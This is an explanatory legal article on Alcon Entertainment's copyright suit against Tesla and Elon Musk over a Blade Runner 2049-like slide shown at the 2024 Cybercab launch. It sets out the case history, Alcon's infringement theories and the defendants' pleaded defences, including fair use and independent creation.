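# Alcon Entertainment v. Tesla and Musk: the Blade Runner 2049 copyright suit over a Cybercab launch image

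## The Cybercab launch, the slide and the lawsuit

*Alcon Entertainment v. Tesla* is a copyright lawsuit in the federal trial court in Los Angeles. It concerns a slide that Elon Musk showed for about 11 seconds on October 10, 2024, while introducing the Cybercab, Tesla's self-driving taxi. The slide looked much like a well-known image from the science-fiction film *Blade Runner 2049* (2017). Hours earlier, Alcon Entertainment, which produced the film, had refused to let Tesla use that image. Alcon alleges that Tesla and Musk then put the film, or a still from it, into an AI image generator and showed the output. Tesla says its employees made the slide in Photoshop from a stock photo.

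In February 2026, Judge George H. Wu of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to dismiss the copyright claim against Tesla and Musk in *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc., et al* (2026). He found that Alcon had plausibly alleged that they copied its film, or a still from it, into an image generator. He did not decide whether they did so, whether the slide is unlawfully similar to the film, or whether fair use (a defence that permits some unlicensed copying) would excuse them.

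*Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, wrongly describes the event as a promotion for the Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, instead of the Cybercab. The Cybertruck comes up in the case only because Alcon alleges that Musk also borrowed from the *Blade Runner* films when he unveiled it in November 2019. Loeb & Loeb also states as fact that the slide was AI-generated, but that has not been established.

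### The parties and the court

Alcon is an independent film and television studio based in Los Angeles. Its other films include *The Blind Side* (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Sued Over 'Blade Runner' Imagery During Robotaxi Unveiling*, 2024). Alcon states in its January 2026 brief, *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities Opposing Defendants Tesla's and Musk's Motion*, that it owns the copyright in *Blade Runner 2049* and holds the exclusive right to make new works derived from the original 1982 *Blade Runner*.

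Alcon sued Tesla, its chief executive Musk personally, and Warner Bros. Discovery, the media conglomerate whose studio lot hosted the launch. A Warner subsidiary had also distributed *Blade Runner 2049* in American cinemas, which partly explains why Tesla took its request for the picture to Warner.

Judge Wu has handled the case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, a trial court, since its early motions. Alcon, Tesla and Musk have all demanded a jury, so jurors will decide the disputed facts if the suit reaches trial.

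### October 10, 2024

Much of what happened at the launch is undisputed, because Tesla and Musk have each filed an answer to Alcon's complaint. In an answer, a defendant admits each allegation, denies it, or says it doesn't know whether the allegation is true, which counts as a denial. The hours before the show are less clear, and much of the account comes from Alcon alone.

In its answer, Tesla (2026) admits that it signed a contract with Warner Bros. Studio Operations on September 6, 2024 for an in-person event and paid to use space on the Warner lot in Burbank, California. It also admits telling Warner that it would livestream the event, titled "We, Robot". Besides the Cybercab, Tesla planned to present Optimus, its humanoid robot.

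Alcon alleges that Tesla and Musk told Warner they wanted a particular still from *Blade Runner 2049*, called Image A in court papers, for Musk's speech. It also alleges that Tesla had a high-resolution copy of the still by the day of the launch, and that until shortly before it began, Tesla and Musk believed Warner either had granted them the rights or would. Tesla denies that Warner ever authorised the use or promised to. In *Musk's Answer and Defenses to Alcon's TAC* (2026), Musk denies that he relied on using Image A in planning the event.

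Whatever Tesla believed, Warner could not license the picture for the whole world. Tesla admits that a contact named Heath told it as much: to broadcast anything containing the image outside the United States and Canada, it would need a further licence from another company. At about noon on the day of the show Tesla got in touch with Sony Pictures Entertainment, and David Adametz, a senior manager of creative content at Tesla, took part in that exchange. (Tesla's lawyers give the date as October 20. This looks like a slip for October 10, since by the 20th the show was long over.)

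Tesla also admits that it never contacted Alcon directly, so someone else must have conveyed the request. Early press reports differed on whether Tesla had made contact itself. Bloomberg Law reported Alcon's complaint that Tesla had not reached out until the day of the event, while Fox Business, in *'Blade Runner 2049' company takes jabs at Elon Musk in lawsuit*, described the refused request as Warner's.

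Alcon says it first heard of the plan six hours before the scheduled start. Judge Wu of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recorded that figure in April 2025, in *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc., et al* (2025), when he summarised an earlier version of the complaint. In the later version, Alcon alleges that Tesla and Musk had "five hours or so" to change their plans after Alcon refused. If both figures are right, Alcon considered and rejected the request within about an hour.

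Alcon alleges that, besides refusing the use of Image A, it asked the executives handling the request to pass on that the event should not suggest any link between the film and Tesla or Musk. It is less clear whether that message got through. By January 2026, Alcon's lawyers were pleading only as one alternative that Tesla and Musk knew of this broader objection, as distinct from the refusal of Image A. Tesla denies that Musk received the information that Alcon says reached him.

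The show is easier to reconstruct because Judge Wu watched the recording and checked Alcon's account against it. A Tesla representative opened by thanking Warner for hosting, called the lot the birthplace of many epic films, and asked who could show the audience the future better than Musk. Musk then rode through the lot's streets in a Cybercab, took the stage, and said that in many science-fiction films the future is "dark and dismal". The screen showed the Earth from space for two seconds, with the words "What Kind of World Do We Want to Live In?"

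The disputed slide, which court papers call Image C, came next and carried the words "Not This". It filled the screen for about 11 seconds, during which Musk said, "I love 'Blade Runner,' but I don't know if we want that future." He added that "we want that duster he's wearing" (a long, loose coat) but not "the bleak apocalypse". Other images followed, and he moved on to the future he thought Tesla's products would bring.

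Tesla and Musk admit nearly all of this but deny that Musk used the slide to set the theme of the event. The parties also disagree about what he conveyed to the audience. Alcon argued in 2025 that the voiceover plainly identified the slide as a scene from its film. After watching the presentation, Judge Wu called that inaccurate and said Musk had mentioned "Blade Runner", or at the very most suggested that the slide depicted it. That seems a fair reading, though "he's wearing", which Musk said a few seconds after "Blade Runner", does sound like a remark about the man on the screen. Musk did not specify which of the two films he meant. Alcon says that people commonly use "Blade Runner" as shorthand for the sequel, and that Musk does so himself.

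Several hundred people saw the slide in person. Alcon says millions watched the livestream or its many reposts. Tesla admits that it streamed and reposted the speech.

### The two pictures

The fullest descriptions of both images come from Alcon's complaint, as Judge Wu summarised it in the April 2025 ruling, so Alcon chose which details to emphasise.

Image A shows K, the film's android hero, from behind. He has close-cropped hair and wears a long coat. Next to him is his "spinner", a flying car that can act on its own. He is looking out over the devastated city of Las Vegas, and orange light fills the scene. The still comes from a sequence in which K leaves the car and walks through the ruins, where he will find Deckard, the main character of the 1982 film. Alcon used it as the lead picture in the publicity before the film's release in October 2017, and it is still the cover image of the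 official trailer on YouTube. Alcon calls it the most recognisable still from the film.

Image C also shows a man from behind, almost entirely in silhouette, with close-cropped hair and a long coat. He is surveying the abandoned ruins of a city in misty orange light. The words "Not This" appear in the upper-left corner, over part of the orange sky. In its complaint, Alcon said the slide looks at first like a film still, "although it isn't".

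The slide therefore repeats the film's pose, haircut, coat, ruins and colour. It appears to leave out the car, since Alcon mentions no vehicle when it describes the slide, and neither does Fortune (2024), whose reporter saw a figure in a trench coat before a desolate, orange-lit landscape. The slide also doesn't identify its city as Las Vegas, where K's scene is set. Judge Wu thought it uncontroversial that the slide and the film stills had "several similarities", but added that he was not ruling on "substantial similarity", which is a stricter legal test.

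The letters A, B and C come from the exhibits to an earlier complaint. Exhibit A was the publicity still, Exhibit B was a group of other stills from the Las Vegas sequence, and Exhibit C was the slide.

### From the first complaint to the answers

Alcon sued eleven days after the launch. It then needed sixteen months and three rewritten complaints to get the case past the opening stage. Alcon was partly responsible for the delay, because its complaints were long and Judge Wu grew impatient with them.

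Judge Wu issued a "tentative ruling" before each of the main hearings. This is a written draft that the lawyers see in advance so they can argue against it at the hearing. The judge may then change or adopt it.

- October 21, 2024: Alcon files suit, alleging copyright infringement and false endorsement (misleading the public into thinking that Alcon had some tie to Tesla). It asserts that it refused all permissions and that Tesla used AI to "do it all anyway", in the words that ABC News quoted in *'Blade Runner 2049' producers sue Elon Musk and Tesla over AI image*.
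- February 2025: The defendants ask Judge Wu to throw the suit out. Alcon files a First Amended Complaint on February 13, which makes those motions moot, and the defendants file new ones.
- April 4 and 7, 2025: Judge Wu issues a 36-page tentative ruling and hears argument. The claim of direct copyright infringement against Tesla and Musk survives. He dismisses some of the others and lets Alcon try again on part of what he has cut.
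- June 2025: Alcon files a Second Amended Complaint. It runs to 96 pages, by the count of the legal news service Law360 in *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc. et al*.
- September 9 and 11, 2025: Judge Wu issues a second tentative ruling and adopts it after a hearing. More claims fall, while the core infringement claim goes on. He writes of Alcon's "proclivity towards overdoing things", and limits the next complaint to 20 pages, as the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *Judge Wu tentative ruling that Alcon Entertainment's direct copyright claim v. Tesla* (2025).
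- October 2, 2025: Alcon files the Third Amended Complaint, now with only two claims. One is direct infringement, against Tesla and Musk. The other is contributory infringement, meaning that a defendant knowingly helped or induced someone else to infringe, and it names only Warner.
- December 2025: Tesla and Musk move to dismiss the claim against them. Alcon files its opposition on January 7, 2026.
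- February 3, 2026: Judge Wu issues the tentative ruling denying that motion. He hears argument on February 5 and then adopts the draft as his final ruling, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.
- March 5, 2026: Tesla and Musk file their answers, in which they deny infringement and set out their defences.

### What Alcon has to prove

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, such as the dialogue of a play or the shots and characters of a film. Under section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, it does not protect ideas, so any director may show a lonely man walking through a ruined city. A large part of the dispute over the slide is about how much of K's walk through Las Vegas is an idea of that kind and how much is protected expression.

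The owner of a copyright holds several exclusive rights under section 106 of the same Act, and Alcon relies on three of them:

- the right to reproduce the work, meaning to make copies of it. Alcon alleges that Tesla and Musk violated this right by copying the film or a still into an image generator;
- the right to prepare derivative works, meaning adaptations such as a sequel or an illustration. Alcon alleges that the slide is an unlicensed adaptation of its film;
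- the right to display the work publicly, which for a film covers its individual images. Alcon alleges that Tesla and Musk violated this right by putting the slide on the screen and the livestream.

These rights are independent, so an owner needs to show a violation of only one to have a case. In principle, Alcon could fail to show that the slide resembles its film too closely and still win on the copying it says took place beforehand. Tesla and Musk dispute that the law allows this.

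Whichever right is at stake, a plaintiff has to show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected parts of the work. The registered copyright here covers *Blade Runner 2049* as a whole. Alcon treats Image A as a protected part of the film and does not sue over it as a separate photograph. Tesla and Musk did not contest ownership on the motion to dismiss, but it may still become an issue because Tesla has since pleaded that Alcon does not hold the rights it is suing over.

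To prove copying, a plaintiff must show two things. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Wu, set them out in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over the opening of "Stairway to Heaven". The first is that the defendant actually copied the work rather than creating something similar independently. The second is "unlawful appropriation", which ordinarily means that the works are substantially similar in what copyright protects. Either can be true without the other. Two photographers can take nearly the same picture of the same ruin without having seen each other's work, and a painter can study a film frame by frame but use only its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

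In the February ruling, Judge Wu accepted Alcon's allegation that Tesla and Musk had put an exact copy of its work into an image generator. He thought this theory did not appear to require a finding of substantial similarity, and he did not rule on similarity, as Reason (2026) correctly reported. Some reports confuse this allegation with the claim that the resulting image was substantially similar. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Wu's tentative ruling rejects Elon Musk's motion to dismiss copyright claim* (2026) wrongly says that the judge accepted the similarity allegation.

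### What a judge may consider on a motion to dismiss

A defendant who moves to dismiss under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure argues that the complaint fails to state a valid claim even if the facts it alleges are true. The judge accepts those facts and draws reasonable inferences from them in the plaintiff's favour, but need not accept the plaintiff's legal conclusions. The facts must support a claim that is plausible on its face, which is a lower standard than probable. The judge may dismiss only if the complaint lacks a recognised legal theory or enough facts to support one.

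The judge may also consider only the complaint and its attachments, certain matters beyond reasonable dispute of which he may take notice, and documents that the complaint relies on and that nobody disputes are genuine. In April 2025 the parties agreed that Judge Wu could consider the film, the recording of the event, and the slide.

Judge Wu did not rely on two other items. Warner had submitted what it said was the only contract for the event, but Alcon objected, and Judge Wu held that Warner could not establish its own account of the event contract at this stage. Tesla had submitted the stock image from which it said its staff made the slide, but Judge Wu could not credit that either, because it contradicted the facts in Alcon's complaint. The image was perhaps Tesla's most useful evidence, but it did not help Tesla in the first sixteen months of the case.

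That restriction applies only to this kind of motion. Now that Tesla and Musk have answered the complaint, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. Tesla can submit its stock photo as evidence, and Alcon can ask for the files, drafts and messages from the afternoon of October 10.

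## Alcon's case

Alcon's copyright claim is more complicated than its refusal, which is simple, partly because Alcon doesn't know first-hand how Tesla made the slide. It has therefore pleaded two theories of infringement.

### Why Alcon refused

Some of Alcon's reasons were commercial. It licenses parts of *Blade Runner 2049* to car makers for advertising, and says that being able to offer one brand exclusive rights is valuable. The business magazine Entrepreneur reported that Alcon, in its first complaint, put earlier deals with car brands in the eight figures. When Tesla held its launch, Alcon was also in talks with at least one car brand about *Blade Runner 2099*, a television series for Amazon Prime. In a statement quoted by the newspaper BusinessWorld, Alcon said the defendants' conduct was likely to confuse such partners.

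Alcon's other reason was its objection to Musk's "massively amplified, highly politicized, capricious and arbitrary behavior", which it said sometimes veers into hate speech. The objection was permanent and covered every company he owned, according to the summary of the complaint by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California.

Alcon didn't legally need a good reason to refuse permission. Its March 2025 brief cited *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), in which the Ninth Circuit said that the right to control a work includes the decision to withhold it from the public. A juror could therefore think the refusal petty and still find infringement. But Alcon could withhold only what it owned, so it couldn't stop Tesla from showing a different image of orange ruins or Musk from talking about *Blade Runner*.

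The refusal is probably more useful to Alcon as evidence, because the request before it shows that people at Tesla knew the film and wanted a picture from it only hours before Musk showed the slide.

### Two routes to infringement

On either route, Alcon must first prove that Tesla and Musk actually copied the film. Alcon reads this requirement broadly, to mean only that whoever made the slide had the film in mind at some level. It can prove copying indirectly, by showing that the defendants had access to the film and that the slide resembles it. Alcon calls this a low bar because the court considers the whole resemblance at this step, including features that copyright doesn't protect.

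Alcon's first theory is literal copying, which means making an exact copy, as a scanner does, and it relies on the reproduction right in section 106(1). Since Alcon doesn't know what Tesla and Musk put into the image generator, it pleaded several possibilities in 2025: the entire film, stills from it, or a partial video recording. It also pleaded that someone may have first used a generator to make an unlicensed picture from the film, then fed that picture into a generator to make the slide.

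Alcon argues that if any of this happened, Tesla and Musk infringed when they made the copy, whatever the slide looks like. They would then be liable unless they had a defence such as fair use, or the copying was too trivial to count.

Alcon's second theory is that the slide the audience saw is substantially similar to the film because it takes protected elements, even though it duplicates no frame. Alcon again relies on the reproduction right, along with the derivative-work and display rights in section 106(2) and (5). It conceded in March 2025 that the display claim "stands or falls" with the similarity claim. That makes sense, because the public never saw whatever Tesla may have put into a generator.

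Alcon might win on either the copying or the similarity alone. If Tesla's files show that its staff started from a stock photo and never uploaded anything from the film, the literal copying claim would fail. The similarity claim could still succeed, because a person can also imitate a film in Photoshop.

Tesla says that it created the slide independently. Alcon answers that this defence isn't available even on Tesla's own account of how it made the picture, because within a few hours Tesla and Musk had asked for a still from the film, produced an image resembling it, and shown that image while Musk talked about *Blade Runner*. This is good evidence that they had the film in mind, but it doesn't establish that they took anything copyright protects. The similarity claim therefore depends on what Alcon can say it owns.

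### What Alcon says the slide took

When courts compare films, they look at elements such as plot, character, setting, theme and mood. Alcon built its list of protected elements along the same lines. In the Third Amended Complaint it alleges that the slide took five:

- **K:** a blade runner (a hunter of rogue androids) in a duster, with close-cropped hair, in silhouette or nearly so, surveying a ruined city in orange light.
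- **The setting:** a city in ruins after an apocalypse, lit in orange, which holds answers about how humans and AI should relate to each other and which a blade runner is about to explore.
- **The theme:** what Alcon calls the "Urgent Human-AI Decision Point", meaning that society must soon choose how to live with artificial intelligence, and that a wrong choice leads to ruin.
- **The mood:** anxiety, fear and urgency about that choice.
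- **The combination:** all of the above together, even if copyright protects none of them separately.

Tesla denies that any of these is protectable.

Alcon makes three arguments about K. The most modest is that he is one ingredient of the film, to be weighed along with the setting and other elements. A more ambitious argument is that copyright protects K in his own right because he "constitutes the story being told", a test the Ninth Circuit has used since the 1950s. The film follows K almost throughout, as he begins as an obedient killer of his own kind, comes to believe that he may have a soul, loses that hope, and rebels anyway. This account of the film is fair, but the slide shows none of these events.

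The third argument comes from *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a dispute over a writer's unlicensed treatment for a *Rocky* sequel. Alcon reads the case to mean that someone who presents a character as Rocky Balboa copies the whole character, so a court doesn't need to assess how similar the two are. Alcon says Musk did the same with K. However, the writer in that case used Rocky's name, while Musk never mentioned K.

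Theme and mood are harder to find in a single picture, so Alcon also relies on the presentation around it, and claims that the whole "We, Robot" presentation infringes, as well as the slide. In its January 2026 brief, Alcon points to lighting changes in the film's Las Vegas sequence. The orange disappears for a miniature hologram of Frank Sinatra and for a visit to an indoor garden, then returns as the antagonist approaches. Alcon says Musk's slides followed the same pattern, going from the Earth at sunrise to the orange ruin and then to other images, with orange marking the future to avoid. The argument is ingenious, but a speaker who shows a bad future between two more pleasant pictures will often produce a similar contrast.

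The combination looks like the strongest item on the list. Copyright can protect an original selection and arrangement of ordinary things, and Alcon cites a music case, *Three Boys Music v. Bolton* (2000), for the point that as few as five may be enough. Alcon's March 2025 brief listed fourteen:

1. a male blade runner
2. in a duster
3. with close-cropped hair
4. seen from behind
5. in silhouette or nearly so
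6. surveying or exploring a ruined city
7. which an apocalypse has destroyed
8. while society faces a critical decision about humans and AI
9. which it must make urgently
10. and which will bring ruin if it chooses wrongly
11. with changes between orange and other light marking the bad path and the good one
12. and the same changes creating anxiety and fear
13. while self-driving, intelligent cars carry the person deciding toward or away from the decision
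14. all within science fiction.

The slide shows most of the first seven items, but not the man's profession. The next six come from the film's story or the rest of Musk's presentation, and the last is a genre. Alcon's case is therefore stronger if a court accepts the short, visual version of the list.

Tesla and Musk compared this list to those of plaintiffs who pick scattered details out of two long works and ignore the differences between them. Alcon answers that the defendants themselves selected the recognisable parts of the Las Vegas sequence, put them into one image, and left out anything that would make it look like a different film. Tesla would have had more differences to cite if the slide had shown a different hero or a blue sky.

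Alcon also distinguishes an illustration from a knockoff. If a studio releases its own film about a man in a long coat, viewers may treat the coat as a stock feature of the genre. But if a presenter offers a picture as a scene from *Blade Runner 2049*, viewers will see K's coat and K's Las Vegas, and it matters less that other films have coats and ruins. Alcon says the cases Tesla and Musk cite about generic elements all involve knockoffs.

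### How a still could stand for the whole film

The slide showed one image for 11 seconds, but Alcon argues that Tesla and Musk took protected expression from all of *Blade Runner 2049*, or at least from its Las Vegas sequence. A film typically runs at 24 still images per second, so a two-hour film contains about 172,800 of them, and a few become famous. According to Alcon, showing a famous one, or an illustration that evokes it, "gates" the audience to the rest of the film, so that viewers recall K, the plot and the mood without seeing them.

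Alcon relies mainly on *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a Ninth Circuit case about the video game *Duke Nukem 3D*. Micro Star sold extra levels for the game without a licence. Its files contained none of the game's artwork and only referred to the library where the artwork was stored. The court still held that the new levels infringed, because they continued the game's story. The Ninth Circuit discussed the case with approval in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2024), which Alcon also cites.

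Alcon accepts that this argument works only if the slide itself contains at least some protected expression from the film. A court could then also count what the slide merely calls to mind, which could make a small infringement much larger.

Even with that limit, the comparison is strained. People who played Micro Star's levels saw *Duke Nukem*'s artwork on the screen and played through a new chapter of its story, whereas people who saw Tesla's slide had to supply the film from memory, and those who had never watched it saw a man in a coat. Alcon's fallback argument is that if its theory is new, the court should let the case proceed so the facts can be developed.

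Judge Wu was sceptical of a related argument in April 2025. Alcon had claimed in its First Amended Complaint that film stills have an "expressive superpower" that ordinary photographs lack, and that the Copyright Act treats the two differently. He found that Alcon hadn't explained how the treatment differed, and said he was not entirely sure why Alcon had included the argument. If Alcon wanted the law to treat film stills differently, he wrote, "the best audience for that contention is located in Washington, D.C." He didn't rule on the *Micro Star* argument.

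### What Musk told the audience

Several of these arguments, including the comparison with Rocky and the distinction between an illustration and a knockoff, depend on Musk having presented the slide as a picture from the film. In March 2025 Alcon went further and argued that Musk's words were an admission that should bar him and Tesla from denying that they copied the film or that the slide is substantially similar to it. Alcon's precedents included *Paramount v. Axanar* (2017), a case about an unlicensed *Star Trek* film in which the court counted the makers' intent to create a *Star Trek* work against them.

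Judge Wu weakened this part of the case by rejecting Alcon's claim that Musk had plainly identified the slide as a scene from the film. He left open whether Musk had "effectively" done so, because he didn't need to decide that yet.

Alcon accordingly revised its argument. In its January 2026 brief, it says that Tesla and Musk "at least arguably" presented the slide as coming from the film or being about it, and that the audience reasonably understood it that way. Alcon relies on the context as a whole, including Musk's known liking for the film, the look of the picture and what he said over it. This claim is more defensible, and a jury could well accept it. But it treats Musk's words as one piece of evidence among several rather than as an admission that settles the matter.

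### What Alcon wants

Alcon asked for money and a court order in its first complaint. The order would bar the defendants, and anyone working with them, from further copying, displaying or distributing the film or its protected elements "in connection with Tesla or Musk", or making derivative works for that purpose, according to Hypebeast's *Elon Musk Sued by 'Blade Runner 2049' Producers Over Alleged Copyright Infringement* (2024). Fortune described it as a ban on Tesla distributing the disputed promotional material, which would presumably cover recordings of the speech that include the slide. An order this broad would also limit what Tesla could show at future launches, which matters to Alcon because it says Musk has borrowed from the *Blade Runner* films before.

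Alcon did not specify an amount of damages. LawInc's *Blade Robber 2049* (2024) says it could seek either its actual losses plus the defendants' profits from the infringement, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per infringement if the infringement was wilful. However, section 504(c) of the Copyright Act sets statutory damages per work infringed, not per infringement, and this suit concerns one film. If Tesla and Musk were jointly liable, the maximum statutory award would be $150,000 in total, however many times they had streamed the slide.

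That is less than the "several hundred thousand dollars" that Alcon says an 11-second use would cost at a minimum, so Alcon has good reason to pursue actual losses and profits instead. Tesla denies that Alcon is entitled to damages or an injunction, and says that any infringement was innocent and in good faith.

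## The case for Tesla and Musk

Tesla and Musk say that Tesla asked for a film still and didn't get it, so its employees licensed a stock image and edited that. They argue that a company should do something like this when a copyright owner turns it down. They say the result showed a man in front of a ruined city, a scene too common in science fiction for anyone to own, and that Musk showed it with the words "Not This" to argue for a happier future.

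Tesla's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), which supported an earlier motion to dismiss, described the mood of the event as upbeat and said Musk spoke about the dangers of human drivers, the hours people waste on driving and parking, and the city land lost to parking lots. By its timings, the slide took up 11 seconds of a roughly 19-minute presentation.

### The defences they pleaded

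In their answers of March 5, 2026, Tesla pleaded eleven defences and Musk nine. Under Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant who leaves an affirmative defence out of its answer may lose it, so lawyers tend to plead any that might be useful. Because the rule also allows inconsistent defences, Tesla can say both that it copied nothing and that any copying was fair use.

| Defence | Tesla | Musk | What it would do |
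|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to state a claim | 1st | 1st | End the case on the pleadings |
| First Amendment | 2nd | 2nd | Defeat the claim or limit the remedy |
| No infringement | 3rd | 3rd, with "no volitional conduct" | Defeat the claim |
| Independent creation | 4th | Not pleaded | Defeat the claim |
| Fair use | 5th | 4th | Excuse any copying |
| Merger | 6th | 5th | Remove elements from Alcon's list |
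| Scènes à faire (stock scenes) | 7th | 6th | Remove elements from Alcon's list |
| No standing | 8th | Not pleaded | Stop Alcon from suing over rights it doesn't hold |
| No damages | 9th | 7th | Reduce the money |
| No injunctive relief | 10th | 8th | Prevent a court order |
| No wilfulness; innocence | 11th | 9th | Reduce the money |

The first defence repeats an argument that Judge Wu had rejected a month earlier. The lawyers presumably included it so they could raise the point again later.

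### Nothing copied, and independent creation

Copyright forbids copying a work, but it doesn't forbid arriving at the same result independently. A patent holder, by contrast, can sue someone who came up with the invention alone. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1936) that if a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" somehow composed it anew, he would be its author and could hold a copyright in his version. In *Skidmore*, the Ninth Circuit called independent creation a complete defence and said this is why a plaintiff must prove copying.

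In the Ninth Circuit, proof of access and similarity can create a presumption of copying, which the defendant may rebut with evidence of independent creation. The singer Michael Bolton tried this in *Three Boys Music v. Bolton*, one of the cases Alcon cites. He and his co-writer offered a tape of their songwriting session as evidence, but on it Bolton asked whether they were writing a Marvin Gaye song. The jury found against them, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict.

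Honestly believing that your work is original isn't enough either. In 1976 a federal court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", and held him liable.

Tesla's request for a still shows that it knew the film, but it can claim independent creation if the similar features came from somewhere else. If the stock image already had the coat, the ruins and the orange light, Tesla has a strong defence. If its employees added those features to match the film, the licence for the stock image wouldn't help much, and Tesla would have to argue that the features are free for anyone to use. The stock image could also be a problem if it reproduced protected parts of the film, because copying a copy still counts as copying the original.

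Using AI would not by itself defeat this defence, provided nothing from the film went into the generator. The defendants argued in their first motions that AI had been used to lawfully modify the stock picture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Push to Toss 'Blade Runner' AI Image Copyright Suit* (2025).

Musk denies that he created the slide and says he doesn't know enough to admit or deny how anyone else did. His "no volitional conduct" defence relies on the rule that a direct infringer must have caused the infringement by his own act. Alcon's only remaining claim against him is for direct infringement, so if an employee fed the film into a generator without his involvement, he has a good argument that he didn't make that copy. The defence looks weaker for the public display, because he admits nearly everything Alcon says about his presentation of the slide.

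### Nothing that Alcon owns

The defendants also argue that, even if Tesla's employees had the film in mind, the slide took only ideas and stock material from it. Berg (2025) reports in *Tesla, Musk, Warner Bros. Ask To Toss 'Blade Runner' AI Suit* that they called the picture a "familiar post-apocalyptic scene" in their first motions. The merger and scènes à faire defences are legal forms of the same argument. Tesla also pleads that any use was *de minimis*, or too trivial to count.

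Tesla and Musk's reply brief of January 15, 2026 is strongest against Alcon's "gating" theory, which holds that the slide took parts of the film that it did not show but that viewers remembered. Tesla (2026) answered that a derivative work must incorporate some of the original in a concrete form. It relied on *Lewis Galoob Toys v. Nintendo* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a device that let players alter Nintendo games as they played did not create a derivative work. It also distinguished *Micro Star*, Alcon's main case, arguing that the unlicensed game levels there did contain new *Duke Nukem* stories.

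Tesla also cited a 1983 decision about *The Greatest American Hero*, a television comedy about an inept superhero. Superman's owners sued and lost because reminding viewers of a character is different from copying him.

This seems right. If Alcon could sue because a picture brings its film to mind, the owner of a famous film could control many pictures that contain none of it. But Alcon also has a narrower argument, that the slide itself shows some protected expression, and the *Superman* case doesn't rule that out.

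### A bleak picture used to make a point

The fair use defence starts from Musk's purpose. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk, Tesla assert fair use defense* (2025) quotes the defendants' December 2025 brief, in which they said the slide served to "comment on the societal value of autonomous vehicles" and to criticise the film's bleak view of the future. In the reply, Tesla compared this to Andy Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans, which the Supreme Court has described as using a logo designed to sell soup for an artistic comment on consumerism. Tesla said the film entertains its audience, while Musk used the slide to persuade people that driverless cars would make cities better.

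Tesla and Musk can point to a footnote in Judge Wu's April 2025 ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. He wrote that Musk was clearly contrasting the film's dystopia with the "prospective utopian" future that his product would supposedly bring.

However, the more firmly Tesla says that the slide criticises *Blade Runner*, the easier it becomes for Alcon to argue that Musk presented it as a picture from *Blade Runner*. Tesla tries to avoid this by arguing fair use only on the assumption that Alcon's allegations are true. It also pleads that the use was "non-commercial", which is a difficult claim to make about a slide in a product launch. Tesla argues that the slide itself advertised no product and that any commercial benefit was incidental.

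In a February 2026 ruling, Judge Wu of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California left fair use undecided. He noted that Tesla and Musk would eventually have the burden of proving fair use, which they accepted.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. A copyright judgment restricts speech because a court may order someone to pay for showing a picture or to stop showing it. Tesla and Musk each plead in a single sentence, without explaining why, that the First Amendment bars Alcon's "claims and/or remedies".

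Tesla and Musk first used the argument against a trademark claim for false endorsement, which Alcon was also pursuing in 2025. Tesla (2025) asked Judge Wu to apply *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), in which the actress Ginger Rogers sued over the title of Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*. Under the *Rogers* test, an artist may use a name in an expressive work unless the name has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about its source or content. Judge Wu agreed that Alcon could not meet this test. He called the launch an "expressive" promotional presentation and said Musk had used the words "Blade Runner" for an artistically relevant purpose.

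In January 2026 Tesla argued that this finding "paves the way" for fair use. That overstates the finding, in which Judge Wu applied a trademark test to two spoken words and did not address whether Tesla could copy a film. Tesla also cited *McGillvary v. Netflix* (2024), in which a judge in the same district dismissed trademark and copyright claims together. But by Tesla's own account, the copyright claim in that case failed because the use was fair.

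US courts usually answer a free-speech defence to copyright by pointing to limits already in copyright law. In the leading case, *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that added 20 years to existing and future copyrights. It said copyright already accommodates speech by leaving ideas free for everyone and permitting fair use. If Congress hasn't altered these "traditional contours", courts need not apply further First Amendment scrutiny.

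The Court applied this reasoning to a harder case in *Golan v. Holder* (2012). Congress had restored copyright to foreign works that Americans could previously use for free. Conductors, musicians and others who relied on those works sued, arguing that the public had a constitutional right to keep using what was already in the public domain. The Court upheld the law because both safeguards were still in place.

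Both cases concerned acts of Congress, but lower courts apply much the same reasoning to individual defendants. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the Ninth Circuit said that fair use allays First Amendment concerns in copyright. If Judge Wu follows this approach, fair use and the rule about ideas will probably protect Musk's right to criticise *Blade Runner*, and the separate constitutional defence will add little. Tesla cited *Eldred* to support its fair use argument.

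In Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk, Tesla, Warner Brothers Discovery raise First Amendment defense*, law professor Edward Lee calls the First Amendment defence especially appropriate against "copyright dilution", an untested theory that he considers unconstitutional. The theory generally holds that AI output can harm a copyright owner by flooding the market with competing works, even if none resembles the original closely enough to infringe. Lee wasn't sure whether Alcon was asserting it. Alcon's pleaded harm looks different, since it complains that Tesla's unlicensed use made it harder to sell exclusive rights to another carmaker.

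The defence may have a stronger argument against the gating theory. If a court held Tesla liable for protected elements that viewers merely recalled, it would weaken the rule that copyright does not protect ideas, which the Supreme Court relied on in *Eldred*.

The word "remedies" may matter too, because Alcon originally asked for a broad order. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), the full Ninth Circuit dissolved an order that had made YouTube take down a film over an actress's weak copyright claim in her five-second performance. The court called the order a classic prior restraint of speech. An order after trial that covered only infringing material would be much easier to defend, but *Garcia* gives Tesla a reason to insist on narrow wording.

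All of this may turn out not to matter. Lee points out that Warner also pleaded the defence, and that raising it in an answer doesn't mean the lawyers will pursue it.
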